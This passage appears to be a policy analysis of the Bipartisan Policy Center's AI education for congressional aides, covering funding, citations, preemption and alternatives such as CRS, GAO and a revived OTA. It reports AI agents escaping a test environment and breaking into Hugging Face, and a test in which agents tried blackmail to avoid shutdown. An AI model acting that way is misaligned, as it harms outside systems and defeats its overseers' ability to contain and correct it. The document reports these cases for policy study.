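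The risks that BPC explains are real, and the benefits and hospital examples show how much harm they can do. But its material includes very little about three other risks. The first is misuse, such as a criminal using AI to break into a bank. The second is dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The third is loss of human control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it.

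NIST's request for information mentioned harm from misuse, but BPC answered that question by discussing misdiagnosis and fairness measures. The NTIA letter ends with a list of more than 30 BPC publications and events on AI, including short explainers on synthetic data, face recognition and weather forecasting. None of the descriptions mentions loss of control. The 2020 national security paper was about keeping technology from China, which is a different problem. BPC does not appear to have explained any of the three risks since then. The latest AI item on BPC Action's website, from July 2026, is about education and jobs.

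Congress had much the same gap. The House AI task force published a 273-page report at the end of 2024 that used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025). The center was campaigning for stricter rules, but readers can easily check its count against the report.

GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, describes an incident in July 2026 that shows what an aide would be missing. During a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into other outside systems.

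"Bias" and "fairness" don't help to describe this. "Privacy" may apply, depending on what the agents read. "Security" comes closest, but NIST usually uses it to cover attacks on the AI system or theft of it, and here the AI agents were the intruders. An impact assessment built around a particular use would also have fitted badly, because no customer was using the agents and Hugging Face was not one of OpenAI's test subjects. An aide preparing a hearing would need to ask what was meant to keep the agents off the internet, how soon OpenAI noticed, and who could stop them. The aide should also ask whether the agents ignored their instructions or followed them using access that had been left open, since ignoring instructions would be a problem with the model, while open access would mainly be a problem with the test.

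A defender of BPC could fairly reply that NIST's broad framework largely covers such cases without naming them. Its definition of safety includes danger to property. It calls for real-time monitoring, a way to deactivate systems that depart from their intended use, and reports to the people affected. It also warns that failures of large models are hard to predict. NIST can add guidance for particular technologies, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical and biological weapons among the risks. If OpenAI had applied this guidance well, it might have prevented the break-in or ended it sooner.

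The reply works less well for BPC's explanations, because they leave out most of the passages that the reply relies on. Someone who knows the framework only as a tool for "bias, fairness, privacy, security, and more" would not think to use it after a break-in by AI agents. Even the framework's full text doesn't explain how to isolate an agent or what evidence would show that the isolation works.

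Congress now uses this vocabulary. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" and would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By September, members of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their most advanced models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), but they agreed on little (Nix, 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*).

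### Should federal rules replace state rules?

Much of the disagreement is about preemption. BPC has long preferred national rules. In its first response to NIST, it said that state agencies should adopt federal standards, and it told the NTIA that a "patchwork" of state laws confuses developers and makes enforcement harder. *Eight Considerations*, from late 2025, adds that the success of preemption will depend on whether Congress offers federal standards to replace the state rules.

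For example, an Illinois law that BPC described to the NTIA regulates the use of AI on videos of job interviews. If Congress overrode that law without replacing it, applicants in Illinois would lose its protection.

BPC's main evidence is a Senate vote. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the copy of the article on Longterm Wiki, BPC writes that many senators objected to preemption without a replacement as well as to the length of the ban. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes a broader discomfort with centralizing authority over AI. If BPC is right, a bill with good federal standards should win over many of the moratorium's opponents, but if the discomfort is with central authority itself, many of them will still object. The vote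 doesn't show which explanation is right, because senators could only accept or reject a single provision.

The Great American AI Act is a better test because it combines federal standards with preemption. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, compromised on how much state law it would override and for how long, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The bill still drew opposition. In a news report carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn the current floor of state rules into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption.

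A federal floor would let Illinois keep stricter rules for job interviews, but a ceiling would not, even if a new kind of harm appeared and Congress took years to respond. Companies worry about a floor because it would still leave them with up to 50 sets of rules to follow. An aide who accepts BPC's condition that federal standards must come with preemption still has to choose between a floor and a ceiling.

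## Who pays for the explainers, and who uses and cites them?

Companies that would have to follow federal AI rules pay for some of BPC's work on AI. Google is the lead sponsor of the AI 101 program, and nine companies gave money for the 2020 white papers. No public evidence shows that any of them changed what BPC teaches. There is also little evidence of how much Congress uses the teaching, since BPC gives only a rough head count and hardly anyone cites the explainers.

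### The sponsors

In its launch announcement, the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) called Google "the lead financial sponsor" of AI 101. It also quoted Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who was a member of BPC's President's Council. The announcement does not include the size of the gift, and "lead" suggests that there were other sponsors, whom BPC did not name.

Walker said that "we all need to make it easier to learn about and use AI tools", which Google sells. Google also tries to shape the rules for them. It spent $16.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer. BPC's Tom Romanoff told The Hill that Google had not helped write the curriculum and that BPC kept its "fierce independence" from funders in editorial matters.

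The funders of the 2020 papers were more involved in the work. The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) thanked nine companies for money: the technology firms Palantir, Amazon and Workday, the financial firms Prudential and Bank of America, and KPMG, Johnson & Johnson, IEM and Cotiviti. BPC also thanked 86 people for informing the papers or commenting on them, and 13 of those people worked for seven of the nine companies. Another four were from Google, which BPC did not thank for money. Critics of the industry also took part, including three people from the AI Now Institute.

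### Did the money change the teaching?

The most direct evidence of influence would be a contract that let Google review the lessons, or drafts with Google's edits. It would also suggest influence if BPC's explanations had moved toward Google's views after the money arrived, while those of unsponsored teachers had not. Nobody appears to have published either kind of evidence. BPC has not published its agreement with Google, so outsiders can't confirm Romanoff's statement.

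BPC's teaching most favors companies when it warns that explainability rules may stifle innovation. BPC most likely wrote that warning in late 2022 or 2023, before it announced Google's sponsorship, so Google's money did not lead to the warning unless Google was already paying for the work. BPC has also supported rules that could cost Google money. It asked for civil rights requirements in 2023, and in *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* it welcomed the senators' call for a comprehensive privacy law.

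But a sponsor can pick a think tank whose views it already likes and pay for it to reach more aides, without editing anything it writes. BPC could then be fully independent in what it writes, and Google would still get what it wanted. Think tank executives describe something similar in The New York Times' *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*, where they deny being tools of corporate campaigns and say they team up with donors who have similar goals.

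People raised the same concern about BPC long before it worked on AI. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Bipartisan Policy Center* lists two critical pieces from July 2013. One, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, was titled "The Bipartisan Lobbying Center". The other, by Lee Fang of *The Nation*, reported that BPC was releasing a rival to a safety accord for Bangladesh while taking money from Walmart and its lobbyists. These pieces are good reasons to raise the concern about AI 101, but they are too old and too far from the subject to show whether it is justified.

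BPC also has funders outside the technology industry. DeSmog, a site that investigates opponents of climate policy, lists grants to BPC totaling about $50 million in its profile *Bipartisan Policy Center*, many of them from foundations. That total covers all of BPC's subjects, so it doesn't show how much of the AI work Google funds.

BPC could settle part of the matter by publishing the amount and terms of Google's gift. The Brookings Institution, a larger think tank, publishes the size of the gifts it receives in ranges. *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) lists Google.org and Amazon each in the $500,000 to $999,999 range for the last six months of 2025. Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously.

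### Hundreds of staffers

The only attendance figure for AI 101 is BPC's "hundreds of Hill staffers", from the article copied on Longterm Wiki. BPC does not appear to have published an evaluation. It probably has some feedback from the first workshop, but that would mostly show what aides wanted to hear about.

Stanford's boot camp has better records, partly because the university pays for the trip and congressional staff have to disclose such travel. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* used those disclosures to count 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties. The 2024 group included aides to the Speaker and the House minority leader. These figures are not exact, since Stanford HAI itself counted 28 people in 2023.

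BPC has clearly reached more people than Stanford, but it may not have done more teaching. If 300 aides each attended one hour of AI 101, they would have received 300 hours of instruction in total, compared with 486 if Stanford taught its 27 aides for six hours a day over three days.

Neither number measures what anyone learned. To find out, BPC could give aides a short quiz before a workshop and again two months later, and compare their results with those of aides on the waiting list, since people who sign up for a workshop are probably reading about AI anyway. The quiz could ask whether developers may use test data to adjust a model. BPC's article answers this incorrectly, so an aide who learned the answer there would get the question wrong but still be counted among the hundreds.

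### Who cites BPC?

Searches for the titles of BPC's AI pieces found no citations in reports by CRS or the Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's auditor), hearing records, bills, the House AI task force's report or scholarly papers. These searches can miss footnotes in long documents, so a few citations may exist. Most of the citations and acknowledgments that did turn up are of BPC's policy work.

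| Who | Which work | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Hurd and Kelly on the House floor, 2020 | BPC's work on a national AI strategy | Credit for its role in the resolution |
| *National Journal*, 2020 | Workforce paper | Policy position |
| i360Gov | Research paper | Policy position |
| The Hill, 2024 | AI 101 program | Facts about its launch and funding |
| Copy of Wikipedia's article on BPC | AI 101 launch announcement | The fact that the program exists |
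| Longterm Wiki | *Eight Considerations* | Policy position on preemption |

Nobody in the table uses BPC to define AI or explain how it works. The two entries about AI 101 concern the program, and neither cites the AI 101 article.

The Senate's main AI document of those years does not mention BPC. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by Chuck Schumer, published this policy roadmap in 2024 after nine forums with more than 150 experts. The senators took their goal of spending at least $32 billion a year from the National Security Commission on AI, and they invited people from think tanks including Brookings, the Cato Institute and CSET to the forums. Nobody from BPC is on the lists of participants, while Google sent both Walker and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to the first forum.

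BPC was not prominent among researchers in 2021 either, soon after it published its four white papers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford, tracked AI policy papers from 36 organizations. These included CSET and the Center for a New American Security, BPC's partners on two of the white papers, but not BPC.

The explainers attract few citations partly because BPC took its definitions from the OECD, a federal law and other public sources, which a careful writer would cite directly, as the Congressional Research Service did in its 2025 report on AI regulation. An aide can also learn a lot from an explainer without ever needing to cite it. The citation record is therefore decent evidence about BPC's authority on AI, but it doesn't show much about how well the explainers teach.

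In its 2023 letter to the NTIA, also posted as *NTIA AI Accountability Comments*, BPC supports its advice on impact assessments by citing its own blog post, *Six Takeaways*. The post reports what experts told BPC in meetings, so it has some outside evidence behind it, but readers have to follow the reference to learn that.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's other sources vary in quality. For the October 2023 slides, it took some definitions from the consulting firm Deloitte and the timeline of AI from a web article by Myk Eff. That timeline wrongly dates the "birth of machine learning" to 1997. The 2020 law, NIST or a university textbook would have been a safer source.

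### Other teachers

Congress already pays for explanations of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) guide to its own publications, lists 75 items as of its November 20 update. They include videos, two-page primers and long reports on subjects from campaign advertising to AI agents in cyberattacks. CRS also keeps a list of its AI experts, so an aide who doesn't understand a primer can ask one of them.

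GAO writes short explainers too. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes an AI agent as a system that collects data, evaluates it and acts. A self-driving car, for example, detects a pedestrian, plans a path and steers. GAO also mentions a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, a kind of risk that BPC's lessons leave out. It recommends only one work from outside GAO for further reading, by Helen Toner and colleagues at CSET.

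Publicly funded explainers still go out of date. In September 2025 GAO wrote that agents were limited to specific purposes, and that the best one in a study could finish only about 30% of software tasks on its own. Ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An aide who relied on GAO's figure in 2026 would badly underestimate what agents can do.

| Teacher | Who pays | Format | How current |
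|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center | Donors, with Google as lead sponsor of AI 101 | Web article, slides, workshops | Main article has no date and uses an old OECD definition |
| Congressional Research Service | Congress | Two-page primers to long reports, videos | Guide to its AI work updated in November 2026 |
| GAO | Congress | Short explainers and longer assessments | Agent explainer from September 2025 |
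| Stanford HAI | Stanford covers travel, lodging and meals | Three days on campus | Every year, most recently planned for August 2026 |
| CSET | Mostly foundation grants | Research papers | Paper on agents from October 2024 |

The Stanford HAI camp is the hardest course to get into. It is for mid-level and senior staff who can spend three days in California, and Stanford turns away congressional fellows because it wants permanent staff. BPC set out to teach aides who don't work on AI bills, and few of them could justify that trip. A local workshop or MIT's one-hour briefing suits them better.

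Some groups say openly that they teach from a point of view. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, runs a six-week course for congressional staff. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* promises a "market-oriented lens", so an aide there knows to look for the other side of the argument. BPC's AI 101 article gives no such notice before its warning about explainability rules.

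### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own experts for this work. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, and over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, according to Transformer. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The committee then received the full report, and every member could read a summary. Subjects ranged from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors.

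Newt Gingrich's new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Moran (2026) argues that Congress should rebuild it. In his view, members lost a good source of information outside the industry. He adds that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be roughly 350 lobbyists.

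Support for more in-house expertise also comes from the right. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that Congress needs someone to "help legislators understand what they're not being told". In 2018, Kosar and Zach Graves, now at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued for a version of OTA. Congress could also give committees more staff or expand GAO's science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Kosar calls that team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

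Cost is a weak objection to replacing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars, and Graves thinks an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's dollars. The political objection is stronger, because voters often think Congress already has too many staff, and few members want to argue with them.

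It is less certain that a new OTA would have explained AI sooner. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched. CRS published its first primer on the subject only about a month later, although Transformer presents the German study as a success. A new OTA would probably help more with depth. An aide can learn what an AI agent is from a two-page primer, but a committee writing rules for agents needs people who can spend months studying how to test and contain the agents.

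Outside groups have advantages over an office of this kind because they can hire specialists without waiting for Congress to fund a post and can openly recommend policies. Congress can't match the pay at AI companies, so programs such as TechCongress, which places technologists in members' offices, bring in people Congress might never recruit itself. Critics object that such fellowships often have links to the industry. Kosar thinks they do good on the whole, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for brainpower it could hire directly.

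Instead of sponsors, an in-house office would have to please whichever party controlled its budget. A new majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) within a year, even though it had a balanced board and two decades of work. BPC can keep working if it loses a donor or if an election changes the majority.
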